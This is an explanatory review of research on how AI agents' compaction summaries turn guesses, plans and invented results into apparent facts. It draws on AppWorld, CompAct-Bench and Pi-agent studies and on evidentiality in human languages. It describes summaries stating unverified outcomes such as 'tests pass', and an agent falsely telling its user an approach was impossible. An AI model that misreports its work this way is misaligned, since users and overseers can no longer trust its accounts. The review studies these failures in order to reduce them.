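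*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) measured an error closer to the agent's problem, in which a summary presents what a speaker said as a fact. For example, an assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reads "The assistant began looking up a recipe", though the summarizer can't know whether it did. Annotators found this error in 20.8% of 192 summaries by Llama 3.3, an older open model. They also found explanations that the summarizer had added, mostly at the end of a summary. In the paper's made-up example, someone wants a recipe "probably because they were hungry". Similarly, *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) describes a model that often inferred more than a dialogue contained, including how upset the user was.

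People read these summaries, and some of them were present at the conversation. An agent usually has only the summary to go on.

### What compaction prompts ask for

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official code or documentation of widely used agent systems. They could not include Claude Code or the compaction services of OpenAI and Anthropic because their prompts are not public. Of the 29 prompts, 23 ask for facts, meaning observed states and results. Eighteen ask for decisions, 17 ask for remaining work, and 21 ask for at least one of the two. For example, Codex's prompt asks for "clear next steps", and Gemini CLI's asks for the current plan.

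A compactor that follows such a prompt has to reason about the task as well as record what happened. To write the next step, it must work out how far the task has got and what the user wants, and it may reach conclusions that the agent never stated in its history. A compactor that adds the next step is doing what the prompt asks, whereas the students in Bower and colleagues' study were told to reproduce the story as exactly as they could, so the steps they added were mistakes.

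An agent can't easily tell such conclusions from facts, so the developers of one agent, Hermes, use a notice above each summary to tell the agent to treat the summary as background and not as instructions.

### Entries without a source

To find out how much of a summary has a source, Min and Chen ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the agent operates through program calls. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the compactor, and it used OpenClaw's compaction prompt, which has five headings. Compaction began at 4,096 tokens so that it would happen even in fairly short tasks. The runs produced 667 summaries with about 40 entries each.

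Jev, a model made by TypeSafe AI, then judged whether each entry contained information from an environment output or from the previous summary. Jev answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text, and Min and Chen counted an entry as unsupported if its probability was below 0.5. The last column here multiplies out their percentages.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported | Approximate number unsupported |
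|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% | 490 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% | 460 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% | 900 |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% | 1,760 |
| Pending user asks | 1,384 | 86.1% | 1,190 |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% | 4,800 |

More than 60% of the unsupported entries are to-dos and pending requests. Most of these don't describe anything that has happened, so they can't be inferences that the compactor recorded as observations. A sensible plan can count as unsupported because an environment output can show that a message is unsent, but not that the agent should send it.

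The figure for pending requests is also high because a perfect copy of the user's request can count as unsupported. OpenClaw automatically puts the user's task at the top of the pending requests section in every summary, so about half of the 1,384 entries should be the task. Min and Chen don't count the task as a source, because the agent can still read the original after compaction.

Jev's strictness inflates the shares of decisions and to-dos counted as unsupported. Min and Chen tested it on 300 of these entries that other models had labelled by reading the history. When Jev found a source, it was right 96.9% of the time, but it recognized only 64.2% of the entries that had one. These rates imply that Jev marked about 137 entries (46%) as unsupported, and that about 88 of those did have a source according to the labels. Only about 18% of the sample was unsupported according to the labels.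 The sample deliberately included equal numbers of to-dos and decisions, and of entries from failed and successful runs, so 18% is not an estimate for summaries in general. But the true shares in these two sections are probably far below those in the table, and Min and Chen describe their figures as upper bounds.

Most unsupported decisions and to-dos are gone by the next summary, where only 20.5% remain, and 5.3% remain three summaries later. Supported ones disappear almost as fast at first, with 22.6% remaining in the next summary. But the compactor keeps adding new unsupported ones, so the average number per summary only falls from 4.3 in the first summary of a run to 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones.

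*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) found the opposite pattern in stored user profiles. The researchers gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and had them write things like a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence, which is unsurprising because tasks like describing the apartment required details the models hadn't been given. In a small pilot, the models also updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. Most added inferred attributes at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of them.

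The instructions may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues instructed the models in their pilot to preserve earlier attributes, whereas OpenClaw's prompt instructs the compactor to remove stale and duplicate details. Plans also go out of date as an agent works, but a user's supposed taste in music doesn't. An invented test result may well not either, because nothing in the rest of the task makes it obsolete. Min and Chen's persistence figures cover decisions and to-dos together, so they don't show how long an invented result would last.

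### Tracing the failed runs

An unsupported entry does no harm if the agent ignores it or if it happens to be right. Min and Chen therefore examined the 44 runs that failed. They set aside nine from a scenario with a faulty reference solution, which compares song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. For each of the other 35, model annotators worked backwards:

1. They found the automatic check that the run had failed.
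2. They identified the action that caused it to fail.
3. They looked for a summary entry that the action carried out.
4. If there was one, they judged whether the environment outputs before the compaction supported it.

In 29 of the 35 runs, the action carried out a specific entry. Of these entries, 22 had no supporting output, three were contradicted by an output, and four had support.

In 15 of the 29 runs, the compactor's rewording changed the meaning of the user's request. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The compactor wrote a to-do to send Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including some that Leslie hadn't asked for.

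In another five runs, the compactor added a deliverable to the task. A user asked for a refund of a payment, and the compactor wrote in the summary that the agent should "verify and report the resulting transaction". The agent made the refund but submitted a transaction number as its answer, and it failed because the task called for no answer. Reporting back is a typical last step of such a job, so the compactor may again have filled in a step from a routine.

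Three runs failed because an entry contradicted the record. In one of them, the agent had to total the money a user had sent to roommates, and the summary gave $531 for one roommate, which did not match the transactions. In the remaining six runs, the entry repeated an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete.

Many of the 35 failures are near-duplicates, because AppWorld creates several versions of each scenario. One scenario accounts for nine of the 15 rewritten requests. If each combination of scenario and failure pattern is counted once, 15 of the 19 cases still follow a summary entry.

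However, an entry doesn't necessarily cause the action that follows it. The user's request stayed in the agent's input, and an agent with the full history might have misread it in the same way. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, the same model failed 15.9% of the time with its full history and 23.2% with OpenClaw's summaries, so many failures evidently occur even without a summary. The tracing also began with failures, so it can't show how often agents act on an unsupported entry without any problem.

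### The habit log

One of Min and Chen's cases shows more directly the effect a single entry can have. A user asks the agent for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The agent retrieves that log, which lists each habit with a yes or a no. The agent should copy the log and set meditation to "no".

Compaction happens before the agent writes the copy, and the compactor records a decision to leave meditation out of the new log. This is a pragmatic inference, since the user could say "copy the log, except I did not meditate, but keep the line for meditation" without contradiction. The mistake is understandable because "except" often introduces something to leave out, but the yes-or-no format should have made the other reading more likely.

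In two of three runs, the agent deleted the line after the compaction, and the task failed. In the third, the summary contained the same entry, but the agent still wrote the log correctly. The entry therefore made the error more likely but not inevitable.

Unlike the people in Brewer's experiment, the agent still had the original wording. It could read "did not meditate" in the user's request, but the summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent followed the summary in two of three runs. Perhaps it took the entry for a conclusion it had already investigated. When Min and Chen deleted the entry, the agent followed the user's wording and succeeded in all three runs.

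### Deleting entries that have no source

Min and Chen call their method source-judged compaction. It leaves the agent and the compactor as they are and edits each new summary before the agent sees it:

1. The compactor writes a draft summary as usual.
2. The software splits the draft into entries, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, one for each bullet point.
3. For each entry, it searches the environment outputs for passages with matching words. It takes the three best matches, adds some of the surrounding text, and puts the results for all entries together.
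4. Jev receives this evidence with the task, the latest interaction, the previous summary and all the entries. It returns a probability *p*ₖ that entry *b*ₖ contains information from an environment output or the previous summary.
5. The software keeps *b*ₖ, word for word, if *p*ₖ ≥ 0.5. Otherwise it deletes the whole entry.
6. The agent continues with what remains, which also serves as the previous summary at the next compaction. The procedure then starts again.

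In the habit-log case, the entry about omitting meditation scored 0.15, so the software deleted it. The entries with details from yesterday's log stayed.

The sixth step passes on only what remains, so an invented result that the software deletes can't count as support for itself in the next summary. If Jev misses it, though, every later check can accept it. Later compactions delete far fewer entries (9% to 18%, compared with 30% to 40% at the first). Min and Chen attribute this drop to entries that have already passed the judge.

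An entry can also pass Jev's question when only part of it comes from an output and the rest is inference. Suppose the compactor in the login example writes "Changed line 12 of the login function, tests pass". The editing tool confirmed the change to line 12, so the entry could pass even though the test result is invented. An entry containing only "tests pass" would be easier to catch. Min and Chen acknowledge that their method keeps entries that draw a wrong conclusion from a real observation.

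### Gains, costs and the choice of judge

Min and Chen tested the method on the 168 AppWorld tasks and on 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which involve documents, spreadsheets and email. They used two models and ran every task three times. Their main measure was the share of tasks an agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | Full history | OpenClaw summary | Jev deletes entries | Compactor deletes entries |
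|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

With Jev as the judge, the share rose in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The largest gain is 15 more tasks out of 168. The smallest is two more out of 95, which could easily be chance. Average success over single runs changed less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and falling by 1 point on OfficeBench with MiniMax-M3.

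The gains were generally largest on difficult tasks. On OfficeBench tasks that involved three applications, GPT-5.6 Luna's share rose from 41.9% to 54.8%.

Jev costs $1.19 to $1.52 per thousand tasks. Because the summaries were shorter, the agent and compactor used 1% to 8% fewer tokens. Agents took almost exactly as many steps as before.

It is less clear that the gains come from removing unsupported claims. Min and Chen looked at ten AppWorld tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved every time with the method and failed at least twice without it, and they traced the failure to an unsupported entry in only four. Some of the improvement could come from the shorter summary, or from removing the compactor's restatements of the task so that the agent relies on the original. Two useful comparisons, which Min and Chen did not run, would be to delete the same number of entries at random and to leave out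 the to-dos and pending requests altogether. The method already deletes 87% to 98% of the pending requests, so leaving out both kinds of entry might work nearly as well and would need no judge.

They tested whether the compactor could judge its own entries by using it in place of Jev. The agents did better than with Jev in one setting, but worse than with no deletions at all in the other three. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that only Gemini CLI validates its own compaction, so there is little practical experience with this approach.

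The compactor deleted about as many entries as Jev did, so the problem wasn't simply that it deleted too much. Min and Chen point to its inconsistency. They sent 40 requests, covering 1,598 entries, to each judge five times. The compactor changed its answer on 8.6% of the entries and Jev on 2.1%. But these requests came from AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the one setting where the compactor did better than Jev. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation unless the compactor was much more inconsistent in the other settings.

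Sun and colleagues also had models check their own claims about users. Within a single model, the check separated supported from unsupported claims moderately well. But models that reported the fewest unsupported claims of their own tended to make the most, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With only 12 models, the data are also consistent with no relationship. Still, the two studies together give little reason to trust a compactor's check of its own summary.

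### Support, correctness and invented outcomes

An entry with a source is not much more likely to be correct than one without. Of the 300 decisions and to-dos that Min and Chen used to test Jev, model annotators could judge the correctness of 298. An entry counted as correct if following it would not violate any of the task's checks. By this standard, 92.2% of the 245 supported entries and 90.6% of the 53 unsupported ones were correct. There were 19 errors in the first group and five in the second, so changing one or two labels would noticeably change the comparison.

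This seems to conflict with the failure tracing, in which most harmful entries had no support. One explanation is that agents act on plans, which seldom have a source. Unsupported entries would then also be common behind successful actions, which nobody traced. Another is that the two analyses use different standards, because the annotators of the failed runs looked for support only in environment outputs, not in previous summaries.

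Judging whether entries are correct would address the harm more directly than judging their sources, but it is harder. When Min and Chen asked Jev whether entries were correct, it ranked a correct entry above an incorrect one about 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for the question about sources was 91%. The history already contains the answer to the source question, whereas whether a plan is right may depend on what happens next.

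The method does not check whether entries are correct, so it also deletes useful ones. In one AppWorld task, the compactor noted that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. The software deleted this correct entry because it had no source in the outputs. GPT-5.6 Luna inferred the restriction again from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

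Models also did the annotation used to trace failures and calculate correctness rates. Two separate rounds agreed on almost everything, including whether each failed action had followed from an entry, and a program confirmed that every quotation was in the logs. But if models tend to attribute an action to any entry that resembles it, both rounds would make the same mistake. Min and Chen resolved the disagreements themselves and don't report checking a sample of the cases on which the annotators agreed.

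Min and Chen do not count invented past outcomes separately, which is the study's main gap on the question of inferences mistaken for observations. The roughly 4,800 unsupported entries include plans, interpretations of the task and any false reports of completed work. OpenClaw's prompt has no heading for results, so an entry like "tests pass" could appear under decisions or elsewhere. The closest failure pattern is a contradicted entry, found in three runs, but the example they give is a wrong amount of money rather than an action that never happened. That category would also exclude an invented result that no output contradicted. The study therefore shows that compactors add many conclusions of their own, but not how often they invent events.

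OpenClaw lists the user's task as pending in every summary, and its prompt includes the rule that nothing the compactor writes can mark the task complete. This may also discourage one kind of invented outcome, the false claim that the whole task is finished, but not false claims about a step within it.

A list of pending work might also encourage the opposite error, failing to end a finished task. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled the agent's next action at the end of AppWorld runs. At the tightest memory limit, agents with the full history ended the task 66.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for agents with a summary. Agents with a summary more often kept working or gave an unnecessary answer. Agents with only their most recent interactions and no summary ended the task 77.2% of the time, so missing information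 about earlier steps can't be the main cause. The study used a different version of OpenClaw's compaction and did not test whether a list of pending work was responsible. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary weakens the influence of recent events, such as a tool's confirmation that the last step succeeded.

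## Twelve summaries of the same search, and how later agents read them

Min and Chen started from failed runs and looked for a summary entry behind each failure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, instead had twelve compactor models summarize the same history and compared what one agent did with each summary.

### How CompAct-Bench works

Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent had solved in three separate runs with its full history. This left 200 tasks: 79 difficult web searches, 96 software repairs, and 25 jobs involving files and tools in a workspace. They chose one successful run of each task and cut it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The test then has four steps:

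1. A compactor reduces the history before the cut to about a tenth of its length.
2. The software restores the agent's files to their state at the cut.
3. The agent receives the original task, word for word, along with the summary, and continues.
4. It may take at most as many actions as the successful run took after the cut.

The agent tried three times with each summary. Each kind of task always used the same model (Claude Opus 4.8 for searches and repairs), so only the summary changed.

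The compactors had instructions to include key facts, decisions and tool results, but none to distinguish findings from guesses. To make the summaries equally long, the software had each compactor revise its text until it was close to the target length, which took between 5 and 12 calls on average. Repeated shortening might remove qualifications, since "possibly" is easy to cut, but the study did not test this.

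Agents completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. They completed 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best compactor, and 46.0% with those by the worst.

Compaction may not have caused all of the failures. The three original runs weren't limited to the number of actions that one of them needed, so an agent with its full history might sometimes have run out too. Chen and colleagues don't report how often agents with the full history fail under that limit. Min and colleagues made a similar comparison at 590 compactions in AppWorld, restarting the agent from the same state with either the recent history in full or the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, so compaction does cause some errors.

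Agents depended on the summary most in web searches. When Chen and colleagues withheld both the history and the summary at the latest cut, agents completed 7.4% of the searches, compared with 34.6% when they had a summary. For software repairs, agents completed 71.9% without either and 86.1% with a summary. An agent repairing software can inspect the files it has already changed, but the web holds no record of which answers a searching agent has ruled out.

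### Hypotheses recorded as settled

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the errors in the summaries. For each task, it listed the information the agent needed from the history, without access to any summary. It then compared each summary with the list, without access to what the agent did next.

One type of error is "premature commitment", in which the compactor, with no new evidence, states as settled something that the history left unresolved. The category excludes cases where the agent had already treated its guess as a fact and the compactor copied it.

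This error was present in 56.7% of early failures, where the agent stopped with actions left (for example, by submitting a wrong answer), and in 46.0% of failures where the agent used up its actions. The average success rate is also 56.7%, by coincidence.

The evidence that false certainty makes agents stop too soon is weak. More than 90% of failed attempts used up their actions, so few ended early. The published percentages fit a total of only 67 cases, so a gap of 11 points could be chance. Chen and colleagues also give these rates only for failures. If the error was just as common in summaries that led to success, it may have done little harm.

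The errors also overlap, and most of the summaries behind failures contained at least one of the study's six error types. Among failed attempts, agents were 5.2 percentage points more likely to act on an unverified guess if their summary contained a premature commitment, and 10.5 points more likely if it distorted the goal. These are associations, and a difficult task could produce both a poor summary and a careless continuation.

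The figures are better evidence that the error is common. Nearly half of the failed attempts began with a summary that presented an open question as settled. But these are shares of whole summaries, and each history contained about 28 items that the agent needed. Compactors distorted 5.6% of these items and left out 25.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the classifications, was also one of the twelve compactors, although it did not see which model had written each summary. People checked some of its classifications, but Chen and colleagues give no rate of agreement.

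### The school with a Latin name

In Case C, the agent has to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a coeducational school. The merged school has a Latin name, and its town's history goes back to the second half of the nineteenth century. The answer is the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy, which became part of Veritas College in Springs, South Africa, in 1992.

Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which formed in 1991 when St Ann's College for girls merged with a Christian Brothers' school for boys. The merger and the date fit the question, but "Emmanuel" is a Hebrew name, and Chen and colleagues consider the town a poor match too. In the original run, the agent found Veritas College 31 actions later.

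The twelve compactors presented this one search result very differently:

| Status of Emmanuel College in the summary | Compactors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | GLM 5.3 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, HY3 | Wrong |
| Leading match, with slight reservations | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus, Qwen 3.8 Flash | Wrong |
| Possible match, with clear doubts | Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Wrong |
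| One possibility among several | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Correct |

GLM 5.3 Flash put its account of Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified". Doubao Seed explained away the mismatch by describing "Emmanuel" as a name of Latin origin, and wrote that all the main points matched. The two agents that received these summaries wrote that they had confirmed their findings, then submitted St Ann's College as their second action.

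Clearly stated doubts in the summaries helped agents reject Emmanuel College, but didn't help them find the right school. The agent with Kimi K3's summary soon considered Columba Catholic College and rejected it because three schools had merged to form it, not two. Twenty actions later, it submitted the name of Columba's girls' school anyway. The agent with GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did the same. The summaries can't easily explain this, because the agents had noted the objection to Columba themselves after the compaction.

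Only one of the two correct answers came from solving the puzzle. With Gemini 3.8 Flash's summary, the agent thought of "Veritas" as a possible Latin name and found the college. With Claude Opus 5's summary, it came across a web page that reproduced the question, so Chen and colleagues discount that success.

All twelve summaries also treated the gold rush as part of the question, which did not mention it. The original agent had added "gold rush town" to a query in its second round of searches, and it used the phrase in most of the later rounds. It never explained why, but it may have been trying a kind of town that grew in the right period.

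This is a pragmatic inference about the search. Repeated searches for a gold-rush town suggest that someone asked for one, but an agent can run those searches without such a request. The compactors also made a source error by attributing the agent's own idea to the user. The published template for their input contains the history but apparently not the question, which the software passes directly to the agent. If so, the compactors had to reconstruct the question from the searches, and including the question in their input might have prevented the mistake.

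The agents that continued the search could read the question, which did not mention gold. But the agent with Qwen 3.8 Flash's summary rejected Emmanuel College partly because Warrnambool was not a gold-rush town, and turned to Columba because its town was one. Similarly, in the habit log case, an agent followed the summary although it could still read the user's request.

The false clue may also have helped. The agent that found Veritas College was looking at South African mining towns, and Springs, where the college is, happens to be one.

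### The article with one author too many

The compactors in Case F made the opposite mistake, reopening a question the agent had settled. The agent had to find a clinical trial article with seven authors that reports that 63 people were excluded. It found an article on exercise for cancer patients that matched the number of exclusions but had eight authors, so it decided to look for another.

All twelve compactors recorded that the article had eight authors instead of seven. Three presented this as a reason to move on, and one listed it without recommending a next step. The agents given these four summaries all found the right article, after 4, 6, 28 and 36 actions.

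The other eight compactors left the question open. Kimi K3, for example, suggested that the article might be wrong or the count might leave out one author. Three of the agents with these summaries succeeded, after 22 to 36 actions. The other five used all 39 of their actions, spending much of that time investigating an article that the original agent had already rejected. One of them searched for the right person by name in its last action and had none left to confirm the answer.

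A check for missing facts would not have flagged the central point in any of these summaries, but they differ in how well established they present it as being. Unnecessary doubt can be as harmful as false certainty for an agent with a limited number of actions.

However, the comparison is small. Seven of the twelve summaries led to success, including all four that did not reopen the question. If the summaries' treatment of the article had made no difference, all four would still have led to success about 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues also chose their cases because they illustrate a mechanism clearly, so a striking pattern is less surprising here than in a case chosen at random.

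In Case B, the compactor marked an inference as an inference. The agent had made 145 rounds of searches for the publisher of an article about an unnamed critic, without settling on a candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed two search results that the agent had never followed up. It named the critic as the Nigerian writer Chinua Achebe and proposed an article and a publisher, but wrote that this "still needs confirmation". Its summary gave the wrong volume, year and page numbers. The next agent corrected them and confirmed the publisher within three actions. Ten of the other eleven summaries also led to the answer, but the agents that used them needed 9 to 30 actions.

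An accurate label can mislead if an agent applies it too broadly. In Case E, the agent correctly noticed that its searches were returning spam, but some of that spam contained the name of the yacht it was looking for. Nine compactors left the name out and three recorded it as spam. None of the later agents searched for the name, and all of them failed, though each had only three actions.

None of these cases isolates the effect of a claim's status, because the summaries come from different models and differ in many other ways, including which leads they keep. In Case D, every summary recorded the history accurately, yet eleven of the twelve led to early wrong answers, so agents also jump to conclusions on their own. A proper test would take one summary, change only "answer identified" to "possible answer", and run the agent many times with each version. Min and Chen came closer to this by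 deleting one entry about the habit log.

### A plan that the agent forgot

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) repeated a single compaction many times. It came from a session with Pi, an open-source coding agent, running the model Qwen3.8-27B. Text copied from Pi had unwanted line breaks and spaces. The user, played by another model, wanted an extension to fix this and a report on anything an extension could not do.

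The agent worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's own copy function and clean up the text. It decided to do this, but said so only in its private reasoning. Compaction happened before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards, it built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki restored the session to the moment before this compaction and continued it using different compaction methods. Pi's default method has the model write a summary without access to the agent's earlier reasoning. The pi-vcc extension shortens the history by fixed rules. Woolford's extension, transparent-compact-pi (TC), also follows fixed rules, but keeps everything the agent wrote outside its reasoning and lets the agent query the full history. A run counted as keeping the plan if the code it saved intercepted Pi's copy function.

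| Compaction method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC | 24 of 35 |
| TC without its guidance about compaction | 20 of 35 |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |

In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the compactor stated without qualification that an extension could not intercept the copying. Five more left the question open. The compactor had received a long investigation but not the reasoning in which the agent found a solution, and it evidently treated the missing conclusion as a negative result. The user's request for a report on what was impossible may have encouraged this. In the login example, by contrast, the compactor fills a gap by assuming success.

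Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between these denials and what the agent did later. Several agents reversed a strongly negative summary within a few dozen steps. Only nine summaries did not flatly deny the option, so at least four of the 13 runs that kept the plan must have started from a denial.

All 13 of those runs reread Pi's code for copying. None of the nine runs with default summaries that never reread it kept the plan. But 13 other runs reread the code and still abandoned the plan, because agents interpreted the same lines differently. Across the five versions of compaction, agents that had stated the plan before rereading the code kept it in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for those that had not. This too is only an association, since agents that thought of the plan early may have done better for other reasons, and rereading was more common in longer and more careful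 runs.

Agents can also reach the false conclusion when no summary states it. TC writes no such summary, but in eight of the 11 TC runs where the agent lost the plan, it came to believe that intercepting the copying was impossible. Six of the 15 agents with no compaction raised similar doubts, but they still had the reasoning that answered them, and all six kept the plan.

The result was more extreme with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. None of its 20 runs kept the plan after a default summary, compared with 14 of 20 using TC without access to earlier reasoning. Sixteen of the default summaries included the conclusion that there was no supported way to intercept the copying. The other four runs also failed to keep the plan, so that conclusion can't be the whole explanation.

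Woolford and Suzuki varied the compaction method and held the earlier session fixed, so the differences in results are good evidence that the choice of method caused them in this session. The differences don't show which part of a method is responsible. Nobody varied the denial, so its effect is unknown. The researchers found this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, and Woolford designed the method that did best, so it's also uncertain whether the results generalize. They registered their main tests in advance and had models score the code without being told which method was used, which protects against biased scoring but doesn't make the session more representative.

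### Agents that know they are reading a summary

Pi tells the agent that compaction has happened, and most agents with a default summary showed that they understood this. Nine of 35 mentioned compaction explicitly, and another 22 referred to the summary or described their earlier work as reported to them. Twelve doubted a particular claim and checked it, usually one about trailing spaces, which they could easily test.

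They were less careful with the claim that the copying could not be intercepted. One agent wrote "I confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to do it, although the earlier agent had concluded that it could intercept the copying. Another said it recalled the claim from the summary, then reasoned from it as an established fact. These agents knew that the whole record was second-hand, but they did not ask where each claim came from. None of the 35 showed any sign of knowing that the earlier agent had decided to intercept the copying.

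TC gives more guidance. It lists the kinds of material that are missing and how to recover them, with an instruction to "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence". Agents often made this distinction. One described a finding as "From my earlier investigation (pre-compaction, now needs verification)", and another wrote that it was not completely sure.

Without this guidance, 20 of 35 runs kept the plan, compared with 24 of 35 with it, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.18). With so few runs, the test could have detected only a large effect, so the guidance may help moderately or not at all. It seemed to affect what agents looked for. Agents made 37 queries about their history in each version. With the guidance, eight of these were about the design or earlier decisions, and six returned the original plan. Five of those six agents adopted it at once and carried it out.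 Without the guidance, no queries were about the design. These findings about queries come from an exploratory reading of the transcripts, not from a registered test.

Agents can also doubt their past work too much. One agent using pi-vcc recovered only part of its history and concluded that something had "never actually been verified", when it had been. An agent that reacts to every gap in this way may repeat work unnecessarily, as agents did in Case F.

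### The Hermes notice

The Hermes agent also puts a notice before each summary. Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*, the Hermes documentation, describes a label marking the compaction, followed by the goal, progress, relevant files and next steps. At the first compaction, the software adds a short note to the agent's fixed instructions.

Other agents' notices differ in what they tell the agent, as Woolford and Suzuki's descriptions of Pi, Claude Code and TC show:

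| Agent or extension | Main message of the notice |
|---|---|
| Pi | A summary replaces the earlier conversation |
| Claude Code | The summary may be out of date, and the full transcript is available |
| TC | Earlier claims need evidence, and the agent can recover missing material |
| Hermes | The summary is background, not instructions |

The Hermes notice helps when the compactor has invented a plan, because the agent should not treat the plan as an order. It offers less protection against an invented result, because an agent can treat "tests pass" as background and still believe it. Claude Code's warning is more relevant to facts, but it covers information that has gone out of date rather than claims that were never true. Its instruction to continue "as if the break never happened" could also discourage the agent from checking.

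One version of the Hermes notice may even make an invented result more convincing. According to the notice in a user's copy of the source file *context_compressor.py*, the summary describes "work that was already completed". This implies that everything under the summary's progress heading was done, whether or not a tool confirmed it.

Progress entries could also easily include assumed outcomes. At each later compaction, Hermes has the compactor update the previous summary and move items from "In Progress" to "Done". In the documentation's example, two tests are failing. The agent says it sees the problem, and the user replies "Great, also add error handling". If the agent then started on the error handling, a compactor could reasonably but wrongly move the failing tests to "Done" even though they hadn't been rerun.

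No one appears to have published a test of the Hermes notice by itself. Min and colleagues compared compaction prompts on AppWorld. With MiniMax-M3, agents completed 65.2% of tasks using the Hermes prompt and 71.4% using OpenClaw's. With Kimi K2.7 Code, the figures were 37.8% and 46.1%. But the prompts differ in much more than the notice, so the comparison can't show whether the notice helps. Nous Research reports how much text its method keeps and how well agents recall earlier information, but these measures don't isolate the notice's effect either.

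The closest evidence on the Hermes notice's effect is the inconclusive test of TC's guidance, which is more detailed than the notice. General warnings did little for the listeners in Harris's testimony experiment, though an agent that can still look up the original record has an advantage over them. To measure this effect, researchers could give agents identical summaries with and without the notice, some containing an invented test result and some a real one. A useful notice would make agents rerun the tests more often when the result was invented, without making them repeat every test that had already passed.

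## Marking inferences in the record

A notice at the top of a summary applies equally to every entry. Marking each claim with its source would let an agent distinguish a result that a tool returned from one that the compactor supplied. Many human languages similarly require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying.

### Languages that mark the source of a claim

English speakers can add "apparently" or "I heard that" to a claim, but they can also leave it out. Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004) describes languages whose grammar doesn't give speakers this choice. Anyone who states a fact must also indicate whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone else. About a quarter of the world's languages have evidential marking, according to Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013), in *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*

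Turkish speakers show how they know about a past event with a suffix on the verb. In an example from *Evidentials and cognition*, a handbook chapter, "Ali geldi" and "Ali gelmiş" both mean that Ali came. The first implies that the speaker saw him arrive, and the second that the speaker heard about it or worked it out. The second suffix therefore doesn't distinguish inference from hearsay.

Tosun and colleagues tested whether people who make this distinction all their lives are better at remembering sources. They showed participants 30 sentences for three seconds each, supposedly to test comprehension. Half of the sentences had the firsthand form and half had the non-firsthand form, which the English versions expressed with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". Five minutes later, in a surprise test, participants said whether each sentence was new and, if not, which form it had had.

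| Group | Firsthand form identified | Other form identified |
|---|---|---|
| 21 English speakers | 62% | 66% |
| 26 Turkish speakers | 65% | 42% |
| 29 Turkish–English bilinguals, tested in Turkish | 67% | 40% |

The Turkish speakers averaged about 53% correct across both forms, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 64% for the English speakers. The Turkish speakers hardly remembered which suffix they had seen, and they tended to answer "firsthand" when unsure.

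In a second experiment, 27 bilinguals took the test in both languages. They identified the non-firsthand form 68% of the time in English and 42% in Turkish. Those who took the Turkish test second could expect it. They did better than the others on firsthand sentences (72% against 57%) but worse on non-firsthand ones (37% against 48%), which looks more like a stronger tendency to answer "firsthand" than better memory.

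Tosun and colleagues suggest that Turkish speakers pay less attention to indirect information because they consider it less reliable. Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, point to a simpler explanation. The English speakers only had to remember whether a sentence contained an extra word, while the Turkish speakers had to remember which of two suffixes it had. Tosun and colleagues had already argued against this, saying that an eye-catching word should have made the marked English sentences easier to remember than the unmarked ones, and that it did not. But in part of their second experiment, participants did remember the marked English sentences better, by 72% to 61%.

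Ünal and colleagues used photographs instead of sentences. Participants saw the aftermath of an action, such as a person holding a paper towel. In the test, they saw the action itself, such as the person tearing the towel off the roll, and had to say whether they had seen it before. In two experiments with 196 people, Turkish and English speakers were wrong equally often, about 35% of the time. Most of these errors were claims to have seen something that the participant could only have inferred.

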